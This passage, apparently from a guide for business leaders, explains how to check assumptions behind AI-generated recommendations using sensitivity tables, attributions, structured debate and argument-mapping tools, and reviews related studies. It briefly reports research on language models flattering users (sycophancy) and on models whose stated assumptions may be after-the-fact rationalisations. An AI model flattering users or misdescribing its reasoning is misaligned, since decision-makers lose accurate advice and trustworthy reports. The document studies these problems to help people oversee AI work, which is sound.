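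Dewar and colleagues also found that the assumptions people state may not be the ones that matter. They studied a US Army concept for future warfare by reading its documents and interviewing its developers, and agreed with the developers on 23 assumptions. The documents left eight of these unstated. The researchers published nine of the 23 as examples, and considered only the unstated ones among them arguably important enough to change the concept if they failed. One of these unstated assumptions was that American long-range weapons would be effective. An analyst who asks a model to copy every stated assumption from a report into a table may therefore get a list of the ones that matter least. The RAND researchers instead looked for choices in the plan and asked what would have to be true for each choice to be right.

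According to the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), which guides analysts across the British government, an assumptions log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. In an AI analysis, the agent often makes the assumption, and the person who signs it off may be the first human to consider it. That person therefore has to be able to check the assumption and answer for it later.

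A leader doesn't need everything an analyst records. Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for British government analysts, includes a template with 17 fields for each assumption, such as its location in the code and the date of its next review. These fields help someone who has to audit or update the work, but they would overwhelm a director with only twenty minutes to spare.

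Dewar and colleagues argue that planners shouldn't drop important assumptions without the leaders' authority, because doing so limits what the leaders can choose. A model that cuts a list of assumptions from 40 rows to five doesn't have that authority. The leader could set the rule for shortening the list herself, for example by asking to see every assumption that could plausibly reverse the advice. The analyst could keep the full list for anyone who asks.

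The list's heading can also help readers find missing assumptions. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommends presenting the list with the caveat that these are all the important assumptions the planners could think of. This invites newcomers to add assumptions that seemed too obvious to write down, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical ones come to light this way.

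### How far each number can move

The thresholds in the launch list come from one formula:

gain = customers × margin × years − cost

With the forecast values and the $10 million cost, the gain is $2 million. The break-even point of an input is the value at which the gain is zero while the other inputs stay as they are. For the length of stay:

break-even years = cost ÷ (customers × margin) = $10 million ÷ $4 million = 2.5

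The same calculation gives about 33,333 customers and a margin of $83.33. All three break-even points are one-sixth below the forecast, because the launch would bring in $12 million and cost $10 million. The company can therefore lose one-sixth of the income before it makes a loss, whichever input causes the fall. To decide which assumption to worry about, a leader also needs to know how likely each input is to fall that far.

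A what-if table, which analysts call a sensitivity analysis, adds this by moving each input across a plausible range. The ranges here are invented:

| Input | Low value | Gain | High value | Gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years a customer stays | 2 | −$2 million | 4 | +$6 million | $8 million |
| Customers | 25,000 | −$2.5 million | 50,000 | +$5 million | $7.5 million |
| Margin per year | $97 | +$1.64 million | $103 | +$2.36 million | $0.72 million |

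The length of stay affects the gain most, but it was missing from the leader's one-page summary. A 1% change in margin affects the gain exactly as much as a 1% change in customers, but the margin makes the least difference overall because the contract keeps it within a few dollars of $100.

The order of the first two rows depends on the ranges. In its working notes, the agent allowed for up to 55,000 customers. With that upper limit, the customer row would span $9 million and come first. The lowest customer number also produces a bigger loss than the shortest stay.

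A leader should also ask who chose the ranges, because they are assumptions too. If a model gives too narrow a range for its three-year estimate, such as 2.8 to 3.2 years, the table will show a gain of between $1.2 million and $2.8 million. The launch would then look safe without any new evidence about how long customers stay. The British template has separate fields for an assumption's range and its supporting evidence, which makes an unsupported range easier to notice.

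### When several assumptions fail together

Changing one input at a time can make a risky plan look safe. If the company gets 10% fewer customers than forecast, it still gains $0.8 million. If its margin is 10% lower, it also gains $0.8 million. But if both happen:

36,000 × $90 × 3 − $10 million = −$0.28 million

Either fall alone costs $1.2 million, which the forecast gain of $2 million can absorb. It can't absorb both. A table that changes two inputs together shows this kind of problem directly. For the two weakest assumptions in the launch, the gains are:

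| | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 customers | −$5 million | −$2.5 million | $0 |
| 40,000 customers | −$2 million | +$2 million | +$6 million |
| 50,000 customers | $0 | +$5 million | +$10 million |

These outcomes aren't equally likely, and the inputs may affect each other. A generous introductory offer might attract 50,000 customers, many of whom leave when it ends. If customers stayed two years on average, the company would only break even, before counting the cost of the offer. Best Practice and Impact's template has a field for listing the other assumptions that each assumption depends on. An analyst who fills it in would have a reason to test customer numbers and average stay together.

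Even a two-way table leaves the formula itself untested. This formula counts a dollar that arrives in three years as equal to a dollar today, whereas most companies value later income less, a practice known as discounting. Suppose the company discounts by 10% a year and receives each year's $4 million at the end of that year:

$4 million ÷ 1.1 + $4 million ÷ 1.1² + $4 million ÷ 1.1³ ≈ $9.95 million

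The launch now loses about $50,000, even though the customers, the margin and the years are all as forecast. The analyst can add a row for the discount rate to the what-if table, but only after she notices that the formula doesn't include one. The table also has no row for the trial in one city, but the assumption list does, because it can include things that nobody has turned into a number.

### Explanations of a predictive score

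A what-if table is easy to read when the formula has four inputs. Predictive models can have hundreds of inputs and combine them in ways too complex to write on a page. Their developers often explain individual scores with feature attributions or counterfactual explanations.

A feature attribution splits the difference between one score and the average score into a contribution from each input. Suppose a model gives a customer a 40% chance of cancelling within a year, when the average is 25%. The attribution might be 12 points for late deliveries, 6 points for a monthly contract and −3 points for a long history with the company, which add up to the 15-point difference. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, without the late deliveries the score would have been 27%, below the 30% at which the company offers a discount.

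Attributions need a rule for sharing out an effect that several inputs produce together. One widely used method, SHAP, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. For example, the 10% falls in customers and margin together cut the launch's income by $2.28 million. If customers fall first, that fall accounts for $1.2 million and the fall in margin for the remaining $1.08 million. If the margin falls first, the amounts swap. SHAP therefore attributes the average, $1.14 million, to each. This divides the loss fairly, but it doesn't show what a manager would gain by reversing only one of the falls. Restoring the margin alone would bring back $1.08 million.

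Counterfactuals are closer to what a leader needs, and a break-even point is a simple example. But a score usually has many counterfactuals, and the one shown can steer the reader's attention towards late deliveries or contracts. A counterfactual also describes how the model behaves, which may differ from how the customer behaves. Moving a customer to an annual contract might lower the score only because customers who had already decided to stay tended to choose one.

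Neither an attribution nor a counterfactual shows whether the model predicts the right outcome or how its data arose. In the invented child-welfare records, 14% of type A families and 19% of type B families had another referral, an average of 16.5%. An attribution for a model trained on those records would show that being type A lowers the score by 2.5 points. Without an investigation, however, the rates would have been 50% and 20%, an average of 35%, so being type A raises the risk by 15 points. The attribution would describe the model accurately but mislead a call worker about whether being type A raises or lowers the risk. A counterfactual that gave the score for an otherwise identical type B family would have the same fault.

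The list of assumptions therefore needs a separate row stating that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. Someone who knows how the agency works has to write this row, because it can't be calculated from the model's inputs.

### Whether a model's list matches its answer

Language models rarely state their assumptions unless asked, but they can write a list in seconds. That list could be another after-the-fact explanation, and it might not match the assumptions that shaped the report.

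Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, tested whether stated assumptions have any connection to a model's behaviour. They studied assumptions about the user, such as that someone asking "was I wrong?" wants reassurance, and had models score nine of these from 0 to 1. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate each score from the numbers inside a model as it reads the question. Each probe gave them a direction in which to push those numbers while the model wrote its reply:

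h_steered = h + αv

h stands for the model's internal numbers, v for the direction linked to an assumption, and α for how strongly to push and whether to push towards or away from the assumption. When the researchers pushed towards assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support", the replies generally became more validating, and pushing away had the opposite effect. The stated assumptions were therefore connected to something that affects the answer.

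The connection is loose, though. Pushing a model towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more evasive, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Effects on factual questions were weak. The researchers caution that a direction might capture related features of language rather than the assumption itself.

Another result gives a leader reason to doubt that a model has special knowledge of its own assumptions. The probes for a small Llama model worked best with scores from a larger Llama model, and the small model's own scores were too poor to be useful. A capable model may just be good at working out what anyone would assume from a question. Its list would still be worth reading, but as informed guesses about what the model assumed.

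Asking a model to list its assumptions before it makes a recommendation can also change the recommendation. In some cases, models that first stated their assumptions about the user then flattered the user more. Asking for the list afterwards avoids this, but the list may then be a rationalisation. An analyst could ask for both lists and compare them.

Cheng and colleagues studied personal questions and models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results may not carry over to a market analysis by a current model, but the type of assumption they studied matters to leaders. They showed people posts from an online forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. When people considered what the writer wanted from other humans, 68% chose reassurance or emotional support, compared with 54% when they imagined asking an AI. The models' assumptions were closer to what people want from each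 other. An executive who writes "we're excited about this launch, please check the case" could likewise get an analysis that assumes she wants support for the launch, and few assumption lists would include that assumption.

A company can test an assumption list without looking inside the model. The analyst changes one listed assumption, say from three years to two, keeps everything else fixed and reruns the analysis. If the agent still recommends the launch, the list doesn't describe what the recommendation depends on. To find assumptions the list omits, she can change something that isn't on it, for instance by removing the finance director's estimate from the documents. If the advice changes, the list is missing an assumption.

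### Tests with readers

Very few experiments have tested whether assumption lists help their readers. The closest are two later studies of the web-browsing agent by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants.

The first compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. One combined a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised 65% of the wrong answers as wrong with this display, 52% with a cited text and 39% with a flowchart. But each display came with a different set of tasks, including only two wrong answers, so the tasks may explain the gap. The display with the assumptions was also the slowest to use.

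For the second study, the researchers linked the checklist and the assumptions to the agent's full record, and compared this with the record alone:

| | Record alone | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that the small rise in accuracy came from people accepting two more right answers, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones with either display. They caught errors sooner, but when they missed one they were more confident in the wrong answer. With so few people, the size of these effects is very uncertain.

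The extra confidence may have come from the checklist, and the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the assumptions. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the reader saw a green tick. One participant accepted results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, which is a risk with any well-written list. Two others, more sensibly, became suspicious when the display showed few or no assumptions.

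The assumptions could also do little to help in these tasks, because each task had one official answer. Several participants thought the assumptions would help more in everyday use. Three disagreed with assumptions on the list and would have changed them for their own purposes.

Analysts want to correct an AI's assumptions. In preliminary research for *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), people analysing data with an AI wrote 36 prompts to fix its wrong assumptions. They often had to work out the assumptions from the code, and some wanted an undo button because the mistakes had piled up. The system built after this research shows each assumption beside the action it leads to and lets the user edit the assumption. The 18 people who tested it were proficient Python programmers, who can check an action in a way that most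 board members can't.

The older planning methods have been used for decades, but their results have seldom been measured. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished considering it. The example shows that an outsider can find an assumption that experienced planners have missed, but the company had no time to act on it.

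For now, a company that adopts assumption lists should at least leave out the green ticks. An entry such as "the agent found this figure in a sales presentation, and nobody has checked the cancellation records" gives the reader the same information as a tick, and also a reason to look further.

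## Arguments for and against a recommendation

A list contains only the assumptions that someone thought to write down, but arguing against the recommendation can bring out others. Suppose the heads of sales and customer service both accept the survey and the signed contract, but only the head of sales wants to launch. They agree on the evidence, so they must disagree about something else, such as how long customers will stay or how big a loss the company can bear. If the board asks them to work out what they disagree about, they may name an assumption that neither had stated.

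A lone reader finds this much harder, and most of those in Park and colleagues' experiment failed to notice a missing step.

### Critics, rival plans and contrasts

In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the plan without having to offer a better one:

1. The planner presents the launch and the reasons for it.
2. The critic looks for weak evidence, doubtful assumptions and steps that don't follow. She might point out that nobody has opened the older product's cancellation records, and that the launch loses money if customers leave within two and a half years.
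3. The planner answers each objection or changes the plan, for instance by making the launch depend on what the records show.

Dialectical inquiry requires a rival plan, built from opposite assumptions:

1. The planners list the assumptions behind the launch, including the three-year stay.
2. Another group reverses the important ones and asks whether the same evidence would fit. A sales presentation about "typical" customers is compatible with a two-year average.
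3. That group designs the plan that would make most sense if the opposite assumptions were true, such as a trial in one city.
4. Both groups defend their plans in front of the people who will decide.
5. Those people settle which assumptions they accept, and write a plan that fits them.

The rival plan can introduce an option that the AI never considered. Suppose there is a 60% chance that customers stay three years, which would bring a gain of $2 million, and a 40% chance that they stay two, which would bring a loss of $2 million. A trial costs $0.5 million and shows which is true. The average results are:

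launch now: 0.6 × $2 million − 0.4 × $2 million = $0.4 million

trial first: 0.6 × $2 million − $0.5 million = $0.7 million

The trial does better because the company then launches only if customers stay. These numbers are invented, and a real trial might be too slow to show how long customers stay. But a critic who only argued against the launch would have had no particular reason to calculate the numbers.

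In a contrastive explanation, the AI compares its choice with the one the reader would probably have made, so a second person isn't needed. For example, an executive who would have started with one city might read that a trial risks less money, but a competitor could copy the service during the trial. She can then ask whether any competitor could move that fast.

The comparison leaves out whatever the two options have in common. If the AI assumed a $100 margin for both the trial and the full launch, the explanation wouldn't mention the margin, and nothing in it would prompt the executive to bring up the partner firm's search for a buyer. A debate between rival plans also leaves out any assumption that both sides share.

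### Experiments with managers and students

In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), Richard Mason proposed dialectical inquiry as a way for companies to expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones. He tried it on planning problems at RMK Abrasives, where two groups of executives held almost opposite views of how to run the business and had no time to test whose assumptions were right. Mason presented both cases and showed that every piece of the company's operating data could support either one. The executives disagreed about assumptions, though they had thought they disagreed about the data. They then drew up a new plan. Because the study covered one company and had no comparison group, it can't show that this plan was better than the one they would have reached without the method.

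Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students analyse a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members discuss the case until they agree. Management academics rated the results. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, and more willing to accept the decision and keep working together.

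*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the same three methods among middle managers rising quickly in their companies, instead of students. Debating a rival plan or answering a critic again led to better decisions than consensus, but the rival plan's advantage over the critic disappeared. Managers who used either conflict method reconsidered their own assumptions more than those who used consensus, but accepted their group's decision less. With practice, the groups made better decisions and took less time.

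Conflict may help because it leads groups to use more of what each member knows. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the quality of groups' work with the average quality of their members' individual work. Groups that used a conflict method beat that average, but consensus groups did not. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested teams in which each member held a different clue to the best option, much as only the chief executive knows about the partner firm. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict.

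These people argued with each other, whereas a leader often reads an AI's arguments alone, which may change the result. Cosier and Aplin (1980), in *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, gave 32 planners at the charity United Way of America the same case and assigned them to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions. The dialectical inquiry planners generally wrote weaker reports, and the judges found their plans too cautious. But these planners did the exercise by post, reading a plan and a counterplan without debating either with anyone, and each condition had only about eight planners.

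In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) found a similar split across 52 studies. Case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The results depend partly on whether people take an active part or only read the arguments. An executive who reads two opposing memos from an AI is in much the same position as the United Way planners.

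For her, devil's advocacy has better support. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk found, in a 1990 meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments, that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Devil's advocacy is also less work. Cosier notes that dialectical inquiry requires someone to specify an alternative course of action, and suggests that a critic may bring the same benefits without one. The exception is a case like the launch, where the AI may have left out the best option, because a critic can show that the launch is weak and still leave the board choosing between launching and doing nothing.

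It is less clear that people dislike the conflict. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a business simulation game, using 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers. The people who used dialectical inquiry were the most satisfied this time, and seemed to find the debate exhilarating. Their groups also budgeted more for factories and research, which the researchers took as a sign of better long-term planning. That measure is doubtful, since a company can easily spend too much on a factory. The study also had only two groups of managers for each method.

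### How an AI can anticipate the reader's choice

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive explanations with 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a series of fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI suggested pilates. The explanation was that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

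The system produced each explanation in four steps:

1. A formula scored how well each exercise suited the person's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers fitted its weights once to an exercise expert's choices, and again to the choices of ordinary people working without AI.
2. The expert's weights gave the AI's recommendation. The ordinary people's weights gave the likely human choice, which was their highest-scoring exercise other than the AI's.
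3. The system compared the two exercises on each factor, such as flexibility.
4. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences and added the facts a reader would need, such as that pilates lengthens muscles.

The comparison in the third step was:

contrast = w × g(AI's choice) − w × g(likely human choice)

Here g is how well an exercise suits the person on one factor, and w is the weight the expert gives that factor. A positive result means the AI's choice is better on that factor, and a negative result means the human choice is better. The explanation leaves out any factor with a result of zero.

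Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The researchers made the AI wrong on four of the 14. This table gives the main results, adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions:

| Help | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | 32% | – |
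| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the choice the person had just made | 57% | 43% | 59% |

People who saw a contrast with the predicted choice were better at the task afterwards than people who saw one-sided reasons (p = 0.02), with no clear loss of accuracy. The gain was less than half a question per person on a five-question test, and the test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether it lasts. Another group saw a contrast with a randomly picked exercise and scored 41% afterwards, compared with 47% for the group that saw the predicted choice, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Part of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any two options compared, rather than from the prediction.

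A better-trained reader is useful to a company that makes many similar decisions, such as which customers to offer a discount. The last column matters more for a single $10 million launch, and the contrast made no difference in that column. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help answered only 14% of questions correctly, compared with 29% for people without help on the same questions.

The design made those errors unusually hard to catch. Whenever the AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake that people were most likely to make, and its explanation compared this with another wrong exercise. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that readers chose the better of two poor options. The result is weak evidence against contrasts that include the right answer, but it does show what happens when the right answer is missing. For example, if an AI compares a full launch with a launch at a lower price when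 the best choice is a trial in one city, its explanation could make the full launch look like the best option.

Predicting a leader's choice is also harder in a boardroom, because few companies have enough past launches to train a model of how their leaders decide. Buçinca and colleagues suggest comparing the recommendation with established guidelines in fields that have them, and a company could use its own investment rules. It could also ask the executive for her choice first. Study participants who gave their own choice first learned about as much as those whose choice the system predicted, but they felt less competent and less in control.

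### When an AI writes the criticism

A language model can write objections, a rival plan or both sides of a debate within minutes, so an organisation no longer has to give two teams a week each. But a model can argue fluently for almost anything, as Herdağdelen and colleagues' agent did for whichever option a coin flip had selected. So a leader who finds an AI's case against the launch convincing has learned little about whether the launch is a mistake.

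She can still use that fluency to look for assumptions. RMK's executives found out what they disagreed about because the same figures could support either plan. A leader can likewise ask for the best case for launching and the best case against, both from the same documents, and have the analyst mark what each case assumes. If one case assumes that customers stay three years and the other assumes two years, someone should check the cancellation records. This method finds only assumptions that differ between the two cases, and a model that writes both may make the same assumption in each.

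When an AI gives arguments both for and against an answer, readers can become less willing to accept its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave evidence both that a claim was true and that it was false. Two-sided explanations showed a similar trend in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, but that study was too small to be conclusive. In both experiments, people judged answers that were either right or wrong, which is easier to study than judging whether to go ahead with a launch, and probably easier to do.

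It also matters whose view the AI argues against. In earlier research, people who made their own decision before seeing an AI's advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Deciding first did not protect people in the exercise experiment, where the AI argued against the choice each person had just made. Buçinca and colleagues think the AI's explanations were more persuasive because they addressed that choice. In the same way, a system that answers every doubt an executive raises could talk her out of a valid doubt. It is safer to have the AI criticise the recommendation and leave the planner to defend it.

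### Objections to a sound plan

A critic whose job is to find objections will find some in any plan, including a good one. How much an objection should worry a leader depends on how often the critic would have raised one anyway. Park and colleagues' most suspicious AI checker, for example, caught 90% of the omissions but also flagged half of the sound arguments. Suppose a company runs such a checker on 100 recommendations, 20 of which are flawed:

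| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 20 | 80 |
| Flagged by the checker | 18 | 40 |

Only 18 of the 58 flagged recommendations, or 31%, are flawed. A flag raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 31%, which justifies another look but not a rejection. If the critic flagged every recommendation, the chance would stay at 20%.

Some evidence suggests that objections make people too cautious. In the exam experiment, readers of two-sided explanations rejected more correct answers than readers of full traces did, and the United Way judges complained about plans that avoided risk. But in Chanin and Simko's game, the groups that debated rival plans committed more money than the others. Debate may let people reject a weak objection that someone reading alone might not know enough to answer.

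A company can make weak objections easier to dismiss by requiring critics to identify the assumption they dispute, the evidence against it, and how much the assumption would have to change to alter the recommendation. For example, a critic could object that cancellation records show an average stay of 26 months, while the launch needs 30. The analyst could check this in an afternoon. "Competitors may respond" would not be enough because it lacks these details. The critic should also challenge the alternative, since a decision not to launch depends on assumptions too, such as that the people who answered the survey will still be interested next year.

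### Assigned and sincere disagreement

People may discount a critic who is only playing a part. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested this with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement was more effective than an assigned devil's advocate at preventing a bias towards seeking information that supported the option the group already preferred.

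De Dreu and Weingart's review includes similar evidence. Teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion than when they had agreed. But according to the review, this benefit disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense, so a board shouldn't assume that a fiercer argument will lead to a better decision.

When an AI critic has been instructed to object, everyone in the discussion knows its dissent was assigned. Its objections don't come from a grudge or a rivalry over budgets, which might keep the argument from becoming personal. But an executive can also ignore them without social consequences, as she could not ignore a colleague who sincerely thinks the company is about to lose $2 million.

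If the head of customer service already doubts that customers stay three years, the board should hear from her rather than from a model playing her role. She could use the AI to check the cancellation records and calculate how the forecast would change if customers stayed two years. The chairman can find out whether anyone has such doubts by asking each executive for a written view before the meeting and before any of them has read the AI's recommendation.

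## Argument maps and reasoning that readers can edit

When the head of customer service objects that customers may leave early, the board has to work out whether her objection defeats the whole case for launching or only one of several reasons for it. An argument map records which statements support or attack which others, so a reader can follow an objection through to the recommendation. People can do this by eye on a small map, and software can work out which conclusions still hold on a larger one.

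### Facts, assumptions, rules and attacks

Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, describe a web tool for building and testing such maps. Its users work with four kinds of statement:

- A fact is a statement that the map treats as settled.
- An assumption holds unless something defeats it, and the user can switch it off.
- A strict rule has no exceptions. If its premises hold, its conclusion must hold too, and the tool displays it with the word "necessarily".
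- A defeasible rule usually holds but can have exceptions, and the tool displays it with the word "normally".

The software chains these statements into arguments, which can attack each other in two ways. A rebuttal contradicts an argument's conclusion or one of its intermediate steps. An undercut gives a reason why a defeasible rule doesn't apply in this case. Suppose a sales forecast depends on the rule that people who say they are interested normally buy. Very low advance orders would rebut the forecast. Finding out that everyone who ticked "interested" had entered a prize draw would undercut the rule. The forecast might still be right, but the survey would no longer be a reason to believe it.

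Users can also rank assumptions and defeasible rules by strength. A rebuttal fails if it is weaker than the step it attacks, but an undercut always succeeds. To settle which arguments survive, the software in effect does the following:

1. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks.
2. It rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. It accepts any argument whose attackers it has now rejected, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
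4. It leaves the remaining arguments undecided.

Each main conclusion then gets a label. "Accepted" means at least one accepted argument supports it. "Undecided" means no argument for it is accepted but at least one is undecided. "Rejected" means every argument for it has failed. "Absent" means the map contains no argument for the conclusion or for its opposite.

### The launch in four rules

The case for the launch might look like this:

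| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | A sales presentation gives three years as the typical stay for the older product | Normally, the older product's customers stay three years |
| Similarity | The older product's customers stay three years, and new customers stay as long as they do | Necessarily, new customers stay three years |
| Arithmetic | New customers stay three years, 40,000 people buy, the margin is $100 a year and the launch costs $10 million | Necessarily, the company gains $2 million |
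| Decision | The company gains $2 million | Normally, launch |

The contents of the presentation and the cost of the launch are facts. The map has three assumptions: new customers stay as long as old ones, 40,000 people buy, and the margin is $100. Nothing in the map attacks these facts or assumptions, so "launch" is labeled "accepted".

If the executive suspends the assumption that new customers stay as long as old ones, ABDA-NL first shows her which conclusions would change, and she can apply or cancel the change. If she applies it, the similarity rule loses a premise, so the map no longer supports the three-year figure, the $2 million or the launch, and "launch" becomes "absent". She can then see that this case for the launch depends on an assumption for which the map offers no evidence, though that doesn't show the launch would lose money.

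Other changes have different effects. Each row here starts again from the original map:

| Change | Label for "launch" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the assumption that new customers stay as long as old ones | Absent | No chain of rules reaches "launch" |
| Add the objection that a presentation is not enough when nobody has opened the cancellation records | Rejected | The objection undercuts the presentation rule |
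| Add cancellation records that show a two-year stay, ranked equal to the presentation | Undecided | The records and the presentation rebut each other |
| Add the same records, ranked above the presentation | Rejected | Only the records' rebuttal succeeds |

The label "rejected" means only that the argument for launching has failed. In the second row, the company has an unopened file and no evidence that customers leave early. A leader could easily misread the label as advice against launching, so a board paper would need to explain it.

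The map also handles amounts badly, because each statement in it either holds or doesn't hold. If customers stayed 2.7 years, the launch would still gain $0.8 million, but the map couldn't show this unless someone wrote another rule. A what-if table is better for showing how results change with amounts like this.

### Why the language model only translates

ABDA-NL includes a language model, but a separate program, the ABDA engine, determines which conclusions stand. It computes every label by fixed rules, so the same map always gives the same result. This takes milliseconds for the maps supplied with the tool.

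When an executive edits an assumption, the engine changes only what follows from that edit, whereas a language model that redoes the analysis may change other things too. She can also click on a conclusion to see why it has its label. The tool then lays out the argument for the conclusion, each challenge and any reply, as in a debate between a planner and a critic, and shows which challenges remain unanswered.

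The language model uses the attached documents to answer questions, and the software checks its quotations against the source text before anyone sees them. The model also turns plain English into candidate rules. When a user types a new objection, the software checks that the proposed rule is well formed, and a second call to a model may add warnings. The user sees the rule both as a sentence and in formal notation, and it enters the map only if she approves it.

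Mistakes are still most likely to enter when the model translates a request into rules. Bowers and colleagues note that two runs can produce different rules from the same request. Suppose the model wrote the presentation rule with "necessarily" instead of "normally". A strict rule allows no exceptions, so the objection about the unopened records could not undercut it. The engine would compute everything correctly from the wrong rule, and only a user who noticed that word would catch the mistake.

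### Who draws the map

Someone has to build the map first. The largest example supplied with ABDA-NL covers a court case about who owned a baseball. It has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, and its builders could start from a scholar's published reconstruction of the case. That much work may be worthwhile for a $10 million launch, but it isn't for most decisions.

Readers also can't switch an assumption on or off if nobody wrote it down. The engine can show what follows from the launch map, but it can't show that the map leaves out the trial in one city. The paper describes the software but doesn't report a test with decision-makers, so there is no evidence yet that a board would decide better with it.

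A language model can help draw argument maps. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts arguments from documents and divides them into parts named by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The most useful part for finding assumptions is the warrant, the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant to the claim. For the launch, the evidence is that the older product's customers stay three years, the claim is that new customers will too, and the warrant is that the two groups are alike.

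In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when doctors add it to an existing treatment. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence that it does and four that it doesn't. But 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice, and they support the claim only if results in mice carry over to people. None of the six papers states this assumption, or warrant, so the system adds it and marks it as inferred. A reader who only counted the evidence would have concluded that the drug helps, but the one clinical trial among the papers had found a lower response rate with the drug (27.7%) than without it (36.0%).

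This is close to what a leader needs, because the system displays a step that its sources left out. However, Vink and colleagues wrote the scenario around a drug whose failure was already known. They collected feedback from four experts, including people in consulting and product development, but didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. As in ABDA-NL, a person has to approve the model's proposed changes to the map. But when a user sets a piece of evidence aside, a language model writes the new judgement, so the executive again can't be sure that her edit alone changed the judgement.

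Other systems combine a map drafted by a model with a fixed calculation. In *ArgLLM-App* (2026), a model drafts the arguments for and against a yes-or-no answer. The user can change them directly or through a chat, and the system then revises its answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) uses general maps that each cover many cases, so correcting a map corrects the advice for all of them. It tests these maps on treatment choices for glioblastoma, a brain tumour. A company could use general maps for repeated decisions such as customer discounts, but they offer less for a single launch. The paper leaves user studies to future work.

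### What people report about editable reasoning

Most AI recommendations don't come with an argument map, but many include written reasoning. Several research teams have divided that reasoning into parts that people can inspect or change. These displays can't show whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer, but they might help a reader find a weak step.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a system that turns a reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1 into a tree of topics. The user can add, edit, delete or regenerate branches. When the reasoning depends on information about the user, such as her budget, Hippo pauses and prompts her for it. It then produces an answer from the edited reasoning.

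Sixteen people used both Hippo and a version that showed the reasoning as plain text, which they could also edit. They considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. Afterwards they rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7:

| What people rated | Plain text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
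| Awareness of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their potential decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

These results are self-reported, and the dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone caught a mistake. The rating for assumptions is especially hard to interpret, because someone who missed the most important assumption can still feel well aware of the others. Confidence also rose without a clear rise in caution, which is a little worrying, since seven people felt more cautious with Hippo and seven felt less cautious.

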